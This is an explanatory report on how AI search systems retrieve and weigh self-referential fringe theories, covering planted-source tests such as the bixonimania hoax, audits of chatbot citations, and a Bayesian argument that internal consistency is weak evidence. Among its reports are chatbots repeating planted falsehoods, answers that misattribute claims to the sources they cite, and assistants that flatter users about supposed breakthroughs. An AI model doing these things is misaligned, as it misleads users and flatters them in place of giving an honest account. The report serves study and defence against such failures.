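# How AI search systems should weigh self-referential fringe theories

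## What self-referential frameworks are and how AI search systems meet them

A search-augmented model is a language model that retrieves documents and uses them to write its answer, a technique also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Examples include chatbots that search the web before replying and office assistants that look things up in a company archive. Retrieval gives the model access to recent or specialised text that its training data lacked, but it also makes the answer depend on what the search returns.

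A self-referential framework is a body of theory whose terms, citations and claims of validation rest mainly on documents by its own authors or their associates. Validation here means a check by people or procedures independent of the authors, such as a replication, a tested prediction or a machine-checked proof. Many of these frameworks are fringe, meaning they depart significantly from the prevailing view in a field and have little support there, though a fringe theory is not necessarily false.

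When someone asks a search-augmented model about such a framework, the search may return a dozen documents that share a vocabulary, cite one another and agree. The literature of a small established field looks the same. The system then needs some way to decide how much to reduce the documents' influence on the answer. Removing such documents altogether would be blunter and would also exclude some sound unorthodox work.

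### From question to cited answer

In one invented example, a physics framework uses its author's own term, "tessic drift", for a process that almost nobody else writes about. A user asks a chatbot what tessic drift is and whether there is evidence for it.

The system has to index a collection of documents well before the question arrives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as the first step in the pipeline, followed by query construction, in which the system turns the question into one or more precise search queries. It can reword the question, add related terms, split it into sub-questions, or have the model write a hypothetical answer and then look for text that resembles it. According to *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), splitting is particularly relevant to questions that take several steps of reasoning. Here it might produce "definition of tessic drift"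 and "experimental evidence for tessic drift". Both queries contain the coined term, so splitting does little to widen the search.

The next step is retrieval, which has two main methods. Keyword (or "sparse") retrieval scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A common formula sets a word's weight at log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the index and n is the number that contain the word. In an index of a billion documents, using natural logarithms, a word that occurs in 100 million of them gets a weight of about 2.3, while a word that occurs in only 30 gets about 17.3. When a query contains a coined term, that term therefore dominates the documents' scores.

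"Dense" retrieval matches documents to a query by meaning. A neural network converts the query and every document into long lists of numbers, and the system picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Its results for a coined term are harder to predict, because the term was probably not in the network's training data and the network may place it near some ordinary word. Many systems combine keyword and dense retrieval, which *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes as a way to improve recall and robustness. In a combined system, keyword retrieval will usually find tessic drift even when dense retrieval misses it.

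The system may then rerank its candidates with a cross-encoder, a model that takes the query and one document together and scores the pair. This measures relevance more precisely than comparing lists of numbers, but it still measures only relevance. A document titled "Experimental Evidence for Tessic Drift" will score very high. A standard review of the measurements that tessic drift would contradict never uses the term, so it will score poorly if it reaches this stage at all.

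Finally the language model reads the surviving passages and writes the answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, write the whole basic process as

ŷ = G(q, R(q, D), P)

where q is the question, D the document collection, R(q, D) the K documents most similar to the question, P the standing instructions to the model, G the language model and ŷ the answer. No term in the formula stands for who wrote a document or whether anyone has checked it. Similarity takes no account of truth or reliability, and Hwang and colleagues treat this as a critical limitation whenever the collection mixes good sources with bad ones. One could write P so that it tells the model to be suspicious, but they doubt that such prompts catch false text that reads plausibly. Models have become much better readers since 2024, so that doubt may be somewhat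 dated. Even so, a better reader in the basic design still works from the passages that R selected, plus whatever it remembers from training, and on a coined term it is likely to remember very little.

The system attaches citations so that users can verify the answer. In the example, the citations may all be accurate, since the documents do contain the claims, but a user who follows the links arrives at the framework's own documents.

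A system's exposure to a self-referential framework depends a good deal on how the question is worded. If the user asks in ordinary words about the phenomenon that tessic drift is supposed to explain, the framework's documents compete with everything else on the subject. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mainstream dominates the internet in technical domains, and model answers mostly reflect that. To test the opposite condition, Collins and colleagues gave a custom chatbot ten papers on the fine structure constant, the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, from viXra, an archive for alternative science. They told the chatbot to treat the papers as authoritative and to make no comparison with mainstream work. When asked whether a constant from crystal physics could express that number, the chatbot said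 yes and relied on one author's named framework. Two physicists each gave the answer zero out of ten. Because of the chatbot's instructions, the result does not predict what ordinary web search would do.

However, a coined term can create something close to that closed collection without any such instruction. One example is bixonimania, a fake eye disease that *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* (Reuther, 2026) traces to two planted preprints. Web search engines use signals of a page's standing as well as its relevance, but reordering the matches changes little if nearly all of them come from the same author.

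### What the label covers

The word "mainly" is important in the definition. Anyone who starts a new line of work coins terms and cites their own earlier papers, because nobody else has written any yet. In a self-referential framework, this continues. Other people do not adopt the terms, and when the author writes that a result has been confirmed, the reference is to another of the author's documents or to a simulation the author ran. The LSC documents on neutrino physics are an example. LuciferSun, who wrote them, calls the physics unvalidated in *LSC and Massively Documented LLM Hallucination* (2026), and nine of that paper's thirteen references are to the author's own records or to AI-generated reports.

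The definition is about where a theory's support comes from, not whether the theory is true. The label is easy to confuse with several others.

Heterodox work rejects a prevailing view but can still be judged by the field's evidence and methods. Most geologists of Alfred Wegener's day rejected his theory of continental drift, but he argued from fossils, rock formations and coastlines that any geologist could examine. The theory later became a basis for plate tectonics.

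Adherents of a pseudoscience present it as science but shield it from tests that could count against it. Astrology is the usual example. It is not a self-referential framework as this report uses the term, because its literature comes from many unconnected authors.

Fraud involves deceit about how the work was produced. Paper mills, for example, make fake research papers and sell them to scientists. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites an estimate that they account for at least 2% of all research submissions. A fake paper can imitate ordinary work in its field, so it needs no framework of its own. Someone who develops a self-referential framework, however, may sincerely believe all of it.

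Honest errors are a separate case. Woit (2026) reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…* that submissions in one branch of theoretical physics had nearly doubled within a year, possibly because of AI. A reader noticed that he had counted papers by the date of their latest revision, which inflates the most recent months. Woit recounted by original submission date, found an increase of about 13%, and put the correction at the top of the page. He had published his method with his numbers, so an outsider could find the mistake quickly.

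These categories overlap. A self-referential framework may contain honest error, fraud, or a good idea that no one has examined yet, and its citation pattern does not show which.

### Why such frameworks are now cheap to produce

Writing thirty long papers with a common notation used to take one person years, which put most people off, but chatbots have made the work much faster. Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint server arXiv, told Singh (2025) about a test his son ran on a hiking trail. The son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and directions for submitting it to arXiv, although the son had supplied no technical content. Ginsparg finds that papers of this kind often read well paragraph by paragraph, and the missing steps show up only when someone tries to follow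 the argument.

Chatbots supply encouragement as well as text. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes a pattern in which the assistant endorsed users' supposed breakthroughs in physics and mathematics roughly 15 to 60 times in a single conversation and rarely suggested that they consult a professional. Users who began uncertain became confident that they had solved major open problems. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists novel terminology and unusual combinations of several fields among the common signs of this situation. The new terminology also gives the framework's documents their advantage in retrieval, an effect the author may never have intended.

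Using a second chatbot to check the first gives uneven results. *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) reports how two models assessed a published physics paper whose main idea had come from a chatbot. Gemini 3.0 called the paper a breakthrough until it was told about earlier work on the same question. GPT-5.1 said without prompting that the paper contributed nothing new, but both models missed that the paper's central criterion did not fit the theories under discussion. Both models are now about a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

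Treating AI assistance itself as the defect would be a mistake. eggsyntax warns against dismissing an idea because a language model helped develop it, and Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, argues that a correct and useful result deserves examination even if someone found it in an afternoon. Hahnel's example is FunSearch, a system that found new mathematical constructions by pairing a language model with an automatic evaluator that discarded failed candidates. A person who develops a theory with an agreeable chatbot has no equivalent evaluator.

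Hahnel worries about who has to do the checking, because an author can generate another twenty papers before anyone has finished examining the first. Hahnel allows that AI may well make checking less work too, but this helps least with a theory that makes no definite prediction, because there is little in it to check. arXiv received 113,380 new submissions in 2016 and 284,486 in 2025, and submissions in the first seven months of 2026 were 25% higher than in the same months of 2025. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. It also suspends authors for a year over unchecked AI output, but it requires evidence such as invented references or leftover comments from the model (CERN Courier, 2026), which a careful author of a self-referential framework doesn't leave.

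That author can also upload the work to Zenodo, a general research repository that gives each record a DOI, the same kind of permanent identifier that journal articles carry, so other documents can cite it. In *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, the repository states that it "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions" and leaves that job to peer reviewers and expert communities. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* lists bulk AI-generated uploads as unsuitable, along with papers produced by prompting a model and doing no further research. But Zenodo leaves room for speculative and disputed ideas because removing them too broadly could limit academic freedom. An author who has done some of their own thinking and used a chatbot to edit the drafts may well stay within the rules.

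### Two invented frameworks, F and H

Two invented examples, frameworks F and H, put some numbers on these differences. F, the framework behind tessic drift, has a single author, and H has two, both from outside the field it addresses. Each framework has its own vocabulary, so a search on its terms brings up mostly its own documents.

In the inventory below, an internal reference is a reference from one of a framework's documents to another. A doubtful journal is one whose description of its own peer review gives outsiders reason for suspicion. A risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the theory were wrong.

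| | F (invented) | H (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1 | 2, both outsiders to the field |
| Documents | 30 | 10 |
| Place of publication | 26 in an open repository, 4 in a doubtful journal | 8 preprints, 1 paper in a doubtful journal, 1 in an ordinary reviewed journal |
| References in those documents | 900 | 300 |
| Internal references among them | 360 | 30 |
| Citations from outside | 20, all from contributors to the same doubtful journal | 10, from 6 unconnected groups |
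| Outside tests | None | 1 risky prediction, tested by an outside laboratory |

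## How AI search systems have treated fabricated and fringe sources

Researchers and journalists have tested AI search with small planted fakes and with famous conspiracy theories, but apparently not with a framework of thirty papers like F. Their results still bear on F if we distinguish three behaviors: retrieving a bad source, stating its claims as fact, and citing it in a way that makes it seem authoritative, such as linking to a self-published page as if it were a medical reference. Retrieving a bad source is not a failure if the system then rejects it.

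### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a fake disease called bixonimania in early 2024 to show her students where chatbots get their information. The disease supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team planted two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which posts papers before peer review.

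Some of the warning signs were obvious. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers stated outright that all of it was made up. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and colleagues, 2024), describes a trial on fifty "made-up individuals" and lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder. Other signs take a little knowledge to notice. The paper gives the wavelengths of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green through red, and it sorts people into skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. A simple program could have compared dates and found that its reference list includes two papers from 2023 with bixonimania in their titles, although the word first appeared in March 2024.

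Chatbots described bixonimania, an invented eye condition, as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. Perplexity may not have made that number up, since one of the planted blog posts was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

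Copilot may have repeated the hoax from blog posts alone. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn't Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, but the first preprint appeared on 26 April and the second on 6 May. Osmanovic Thunström designed the test around training data, but if the April date is right, live search seems the likelier source. Copilot answered within a month of the first blog post, and developers usually collect training text months before they release a model.

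Some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name. Others came from describing symptoms, and in those cases chatbots mostly favored real eye conditions, which are documented in the medical literature. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

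In these answers, the systems both retrieved the claims and treated them as true. The clearest case of a source giving the disease credibility, however, came from people. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the medical journal Cureus in November 2024, described 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, known technically as periorbital melanosis (POM). One sentence calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". According to news reports, the article cites both fake papers, but its reference list contains only the second. From then on, a search system could find the disease in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots more confident, which is plausible, though she offers no before-and-after comparison.

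Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after the journal Nature asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree. The preprint server withdrew the second fake paper on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it. The page that replaced it, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), attributes the withdrawal to "fabricated and non-authentic content".

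Later models did better, but not reliably. In March 2026 ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT called the disease real a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information, and Google attributed Gemini's 2024 answer to an earlier model. The companies have since replaced all the models involved, including the one ChatGPT used in March. Asking a current chatbot about bixonimania would prove little, because a search now brings up a Wikipedia article and many news stories about the hoax.

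### The best hot-dog eater in technology journalism

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a smaller test in early 2026 with a single page, which he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, which gets few visitors, he posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It described an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked him first, ahead of some real reporters who had agreed to take part in the joke and others he had made up. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers above ordinary search results) were repeating the ranking. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not repeat it, but it could have either missed the page or found it and rejected it.

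The article had almost no competing sources. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* describes Google's record of search interest in the topic as a flat line. Google calls this a data void and told the BBC that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. A coined term like "tessic drift" also creates a data void, but the framework's own papers fill it.

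Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named him. By then several other pages mentioned his ranking, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. Germain guesses that these pages gave him the advantage, which would mean that his debunking helped keep the false claim in the chatbot's answer.

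Lily Ray, the search-optimisation specialist who had tipped Germain off, got a more mixed result when she published an article in January 2026 about a Google search update that never happened. *The AI Slop Loop*, which Ray wrote as lilyraynyc, recounts what happened. Her article claimed that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within a day, AI Overviews presented both the update and the pizza detail as fact, with Ray's site as the only source. ChatGPT also retrieved the page and repeated the story, but added that the announcement did not match Google's formal communications.

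In a more elaborate test, the software company Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, planted conflicting stories about it, and put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that almost every platform used the planted stories, even though Xarumei's official FAQ denied them. Ahrefs concluded that AI platforms favor the most detailed story. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal disputed that conclusion, and one problem with it is that the FAQ was also fictional, so the platforms had no true account to prefer. The result is suggestive at most, but if AI platforms do favor detail, F's thirty papers would certainly supply it.

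These tests are all small, and a test like this is more likely to get press coverage if it works. They show that the failure can be produced quickly, but not how often it happens.

### Conspiracy theories

The web is full of material on both sides of famous conspiracy theories, so there is no data void. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about nine such theories between 30 October and 16 December 2024. Five were old and thoroughly debunked, such as the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. Four concerned events of that year, such as the rumour that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. The researchers posed as a casually curious user and asked 5 to 15 questions per theory, some neutral ("What are chemtrails?") and some leading ("Why are chemtrails so harmful?").

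They then coded each answer for ten kinds of response, and one answer could contain several. The constructive kinds included countering the theory with facts and pointing to verified sources. The problematic kinds included presenting the theory as an equal alternative to the official findings, playing down its seriousness, and encouraging the user to look into it further. Other kinds included describing the theory, avoiding the question, showing empathy, and staying non-committal.

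Chatbots generally called the theory a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. Perplexity did this most consistently. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, many of them political. xAI's Grok-2 Mini often gave both sides equal weight, and in its "Fun Mode" it directed users to websites that promote the 9/11 theory.

The topic also made a large difference. The chatbots tended to stay non-committal about the assassination of John F. Kennedy and entertain several possibilities, perhaps because some questions about it are still open. They disapproved most explicitly of theories with racist content. Claims that Donald Trump had staged the attempt on his life or rigged the 2024 election received less factual rebuttal than most of the others. Leading questions made hardly any difference. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and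 73% of answers to neutral ones.

FitzGerald and colleagues infer that AI companies build their protections topic by topic and pay most attention to subjects that could embarrass them. They argue that a list of forbidden theories cannot keep up with new ones, and that chatbots should learn to recognise conspiratorial questioning in general. Neither approach would do much about tessic drift, because no company has it on a list and asking what the evidence for it is isn't a conspiratorial question.

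The audit measured whether the chatbots treated fringe claims as true and, in the case of Fun Mode's recommendations, whether they made those claims seem credible. It did not examine which pages the systems retrieved. All seven chatbots are now obsolete, and the differences the audit found between topics are probably still more informative than its ranking of products.

### Which sources AI search cites

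Later audits examined the sources that assistants cited. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants in the second half of 2025 on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, 20 for each of five topics. The study presented each claim in several wordings, half from a user who wanted to check it and half from a user who believed it. It graded the cited websites mainly by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 domains, and left unrated sites out of the percentages.

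| Assistant | Citations to credible sources | Citations to non-credible sources | Conversations with disinformation sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so even a 2% rate of non-credible sources added up. Rates were highest for the war in Ukraine and climate change. Qwen Chat rarely cited non-credible sources, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer relied on them.

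GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. Its share of credible citations was 85.8% in those conversations and 69.8% in the rest. Because the switching was automatic, the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5.

The audit shows that the systems had retrieval failures and sometimes lent undeserved credibility, but the claims it tested were easier to check than F's would be. Every claim had at least one fact-check somewhere on the web, and nearly 90% of the conversations with the two OpenAI models cited a fact-checking site, whereas nobody has fact-checked tessic drift. The audit's grading method might also give a good score to an answer built entirely on F's papers, because the researchers classed publications and research as credible. A framework's own website would probably have no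 rating, so it would be left out of the calculation.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied everyday expert questions rather than contested claims. They took 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, online forums on subjects from medicine to programming, and put all 11,200 to ten models from five companies. The resulting 112,000 answers contained 761,495 citations that the researchers could check against the cited page. A language model did the grading, and its grades closely matched those of human graders.

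By the standards of Seo and colleagues, 27.1% of citations went to a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. In 30.6% of citations, the answer misrepresented the source, usually by attributing to it something it did not contain. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of cases but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%, compared with 30.1% and 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model. Models from the same company had similar rates of both problems, and differences between companies accounted for 88 to 96% of the variation in citation quality. Seo and colleagues infer from this that the search machinery matters more than the language model.

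Choosing an unsuitable source is a retrieval failure. AI search systems can also misrepresent a source, making a claim seem credible by citing a respectable page that does not support it. A New York Times test of Google's AI Overviews found a similar problem. According to Ray's summary, 91% of the answers were accurate, but the linked pages did not fully support 56% of those accurate answers, up from 37% with an earlier Gemini model.

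For F, the suitability measure doesn't capture whether anyone outside the framework has read a source, because it grades the type of publication. One type is "paper or research," and a paper in an open repository looks like research.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 queries on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged about 16% of the unique sources, with the highest share on environmental questions. This is not an error rate, since AI-written text can be accurate. But it suggests that search systems won't screen out papers about a framework just because their author drafted it with a chatbot.

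### What models found convincing in 2024

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested which passages sway a language model's answers when the model is given the text and does not have to search for it. The researchers collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web pages that argued for each answer. They showed a model passages from opposing sides and measured how convincing each passage was by how often the model's answer agreed with it. They then checked which features were associated with convincing passages, and edited passages to see which changes made them more convincing.

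Relevance mattered most, and passages that addressed the question more directly did better. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, made little difference. If this still holds, F's 900 references would do little to sway the model, but a title like "Experimental Evidence for Tessic Drift" would help F both with the model and in the search ranking.

The models in that experiment are long out of date, so it probably describes current ones poorly. Later experiments have varied the named source of a claim and the number of times it appears, and newer systems also take into account who wrote a page. When Ray asked GPT-5.4, a paid ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since replaced, about a real Google update in March 2026, it went through six rounds of reasoning, added the names of two recognised specialists to its searches and looked for pages on one specialist's own site.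 Relevance alone would not produce that behaviour. But the strategy depends on the field having recognised specialists, and the only specialist in tessic drift is F's author.

### What carries over to a large framework

The inference about retrieval is fairly safe because F has thirty papers on its own coined term, while one page was enough for the hot-dog ranking and a couple of blog posts may have been enough for bixonimania.

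It is harder to predict whether a model would accept F as true. The bixonimania papers were full of jokes and F contains none, so a model has fewer obvious reasons to reject it. But tessic drift conflicts with established measurements, whereas the hot-dog ranking contradicted nothing that a model had learned in training. A model that has learned the physics may well dispute F, so the hot-dog test probably overstates how readily a current system would accept it. Thirty papers also give a careful reader more chances to notice that they all have the same author. None of these studies varied the number of papers that cite one another, so they don't show whether thirty are more persuasive than three.

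The large citation audits did not measure whether AI search systems presented an unvalidated theory as a proposal or as an established finding. An answer could cite the same link whether it said "the author proposes tessic drift" or "research has identified tessic drift."

None of the tests included a sound but obscure theory. A system that dismissed everything without mainstream coverage would have passed both the bixonimania and hot-dog tests, but it would also have dismissed H, even though an outside laboratory has tested H's risky prediction. A better experiment would test the same system on frameworks like F and H, vary the number of papers and the share of internal references, and record the retrieved pages as well as the answers. It should use a closed collection of documents, because a fake disease planted on the open web ended up in a medical journal.

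## Why internal consistency is weak evidence

F's thirty papers all define tessic drift in the same way, their later equations follow from the earlier ones, and a model that reads the whole set finds no contradiction. Philosophers have argued for about a century over how much this kind of agreement supports a theory. For a body of documents like F, it provides very little support.

### The isolation objection

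Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified in another way, for example by perception. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defined this fit as mutual support, where each claim is more probable given the rest, which requires more than the absence of contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None of these claims follows from the other two, but each is more likely given the others. F's papers support one another in the same way.

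According to the isolation objection, coherence is a relation among claims, so a set of claims can be however coherent you like without having any connection to the world. Lewis, whom Roche quotes in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, made a comparison with fiction, writing that the coherence of a novel "can never have the slightest weight toward crediting the content" as fact.

A related objection is that for any coherent system, there could be others that are just as coherent but contradict it. Someone could rewrite F so that tessic drift slows particles down instead of speeding them up, then adjust all thirty papers to match. At most one version could be true, and consistency would not show which.

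Measuring coherence can also favor larger theories. Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist in the 1980s, proposed that a system becomes more coherent as its parts gain more inferential connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that larger systems would then tend to score higher simply because they have room for more connections, and suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs. Without a correction like this, F's thirty papers would score higher than H's ten just because there are more of them.

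Most coherentists respond to the isolation objection by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. In Paul Thagard's version, for instance, observation reports have some acceptability of their own. This makes coherentism more plausible, but it doesn't help F, because the established measurements that tessic drift contradicts would then count against F.

### When agreement counts

Matching stories sometimes deserve trust. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness could have told many different stories, so a match would be surprising unless the witnesses were telling the truth. Lewis thought this reasoning worked only if each witness had at least a little credibility to begin with. BonJour replied in 1985 that independent agreement could establish the truth even if the witnesses had no initial credibility.

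The disagreement can be put in terms of likelihood ratios. Let A be the claim and E a witness's report that A is true. The likelihood ratio L is how much more probable the report is if A is true than if it is false:

L = P(E | A) / P(E | not-A)

The odds of A are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem, one report multiplies the odds by L. For a second report, what matters is how probable it is given the first. If the witnesses did not confer, and only the truth or falsity of A connects their reports, then the first report makes no difference once we know whether A is true:

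P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

The second report therefore multiplies the odds by L again, and n such reports give

odds after n reports = prior odds × Lⁿ

Suppose the prior probability of A is 1 in 1,000 and each witness has a ratio of 2, meaning they are twice as likely to assert A if it is true as if it is false. Ten agreeing reports multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to about 51%. But if each witness is equally likely to assert A whether or not it is true, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand agreeing reports would leave the probability at 1 in 1,000.

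It is just as important that the witnesses did not confer. If the second witness repeats the first, the second report is certain whether or not the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 1. Suppose a report from F's author has a likelihood ratio of 2. Thirty independent reports of that quality would multiply the odds by about a billion, but thirty papers in which one author repeats a claim multiply them by 2. Methods that filter documents by mutual agreement have the same problem.

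In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche discusses a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them called Smith. Twenty witnesses independently name Smith. If none of them has any credibility, the probability that Smith did it stays at 10%. Many people find this result hard to accept, since liars could have named any of the nine other suspects.

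The puzzle involves witnesses who are as likely to lie as to tell the truth, and whose testimony is still evidence. If Smith is guilty, such a witness names Smith half the time. If Smith is innocent, the witness names Smith only by lying and then picking Smith from the nine innocent suspects, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, and two such witnesses naming Smith are enough to raise the probability of guilt to 90%. The testimony would be worthless, with a ratio of 1, only if a witness were nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

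Roche uses this point to defend coherentism. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified only if other beliefs support it, but they can accept that a person's beliefs are a reliable sign of the truth. In one of his examples, adapted from BonJour, Norman is reliably clairvoyant but doesn't know it. His belief that the President is in New York makes it more likely that the President is there. But Norman has no reason for the belief, so a coherentist would say it is unjustified. Roche suggests that a fair test of coherence should start from ignorance, with a source as likely to be reliable as unreliable. Such a source already has some credibility, as in the Smith case, and agreement can add to it.

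Roche calls this starting point plausible but does not claim to have proved it right. If it is right, coherentism survives as a theory of justification. But Roche accepts the mathematical result, so the defence does not make agreement among worthless sources valuable. At most, it suggests that F's author, as a stranger of unknown reliability, deserves a little credence, counted only once.

Michael Huemer, who published a two-witness version of the proof in 1997, no longer thinks it refutes coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (Fake Nous), he argues that coherentists can use a weaker idea of independence. The second witness only has to be more likely to agree with the first's assertion of A if A is true than if it is false. Huemer also reinterprets what it means for one witness alone to have no credibility, and with both changes, agreement can raise the probability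 of A. F fails even the weaker condition, because its author's tenth paper would agree with the ninth whether or not tessic drift exists. Huemer makes the same point about a single witness who asserts something twice.

### Consistency and prediction in numbers

Likelihood ratios can also measure how strongly consistency supports a theory. Suppose a theory like F starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that 95% of true theories and 80% of false ones are consistent as written. The ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The table compares consistency with other evidence, taking each item alone. All the numbers are invented.

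| Evidence | Probability if the theory is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards (from 0.10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The documents are consistent | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.12% |
| The documents contradict one another | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.025% |
| A risky prediction passes | 90% | 1% | 90 | 8.3% |
| A risky prediction fails | 10% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.010% |

Internal consistency raises belief only slightly, because most false theories are consistent too. A successful prediction raises belief to about 8%. The theory is still probably false, but well worth a second test. If another laboratory then confirmed an equally risky prediction, belief would rise to about 89%. If H starts from the same prior as F and its one prediction succeeds, belief in H is 8%, compared with 0.12% for F.

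Inconsistency is still useful evidence against a theory. In the table, a contradiction divides the odds by four, a much larger change than consistency produces. Contradictory claims cannot all be true, but the example gives true theories a 5% chance of containing a contradiction because it may be a slip that the author can repair. A system should therefore look for contradictions but give a theory little credit when it finds none.

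The prediction carries weight because it would have only a 1% chance of coming true if the theory were false. The philosopher Karl Popper's favourite example was the 1919 solar eclipse, which Bárdos and Tuboly (2025) describe in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*. Einstein's theory implied that the sun would bend starlight by a specific amount, and Arthur Eddington's expedition could have measured a different amount. If F predicted only that detectors would show small fluctuations, which they show anyway, the ratio would be about 1.

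AI writing tools make consistency even weaker evidence. Someone inventing a theory over thirty papers used to lose track of definitions and signs, with no real phenomenon to check them against. A chatbot can now compare the drafts, standardise the notation and patch the contradictions without anyone measuring anything. If this raised the share of false theories that are consistent from 80% to 98%, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/0.98, or about 1.02, even if every true theory were consistent. The tools may still leave the kind of missing steps that Ginsparg described, but those are harder to find than contradictions.

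Pure mathematics is an exception because a theorem is only the claim that a conclusion follows from certain axioms, and a machine-checked proof settles that. Such a proof could also show that tessic drift follows from F's axioms, but not whether those axioms describe any real particle.

### Theories that protect themselves

A prediction is useful only if the theory can fail it. In *Here be Dragons*, Boudry (2011) examines how belief systems avoid failure, using a distinction he developed with Johan Braeckman. An immunizing strategy is an argument that supporters bring in from outside the theory to protect it from evidence or criticism. An epistemic defense mechanism has the same effect but is part of the theory's structure. Boudry describes five types of protection, any of which can take either form.

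A theory can stay internally consistent because its claims are vague or because its supporters reinterpret them when they fail. A horoscope is vague enough to match many different events, so readers remember the hits and hardly anything counts as a miss. Jehovah's Witnesses made a more specific prediction, that Christ would visibly return in 1873–74. When he did not, they argued that he had returned as an invisible spirit. Sigmund Freud traced all neuroses to repressed sexual energy, or libido, but he stretched the term to cover a general self-love when he had to explain the neuroses of soldiers after the First World War.

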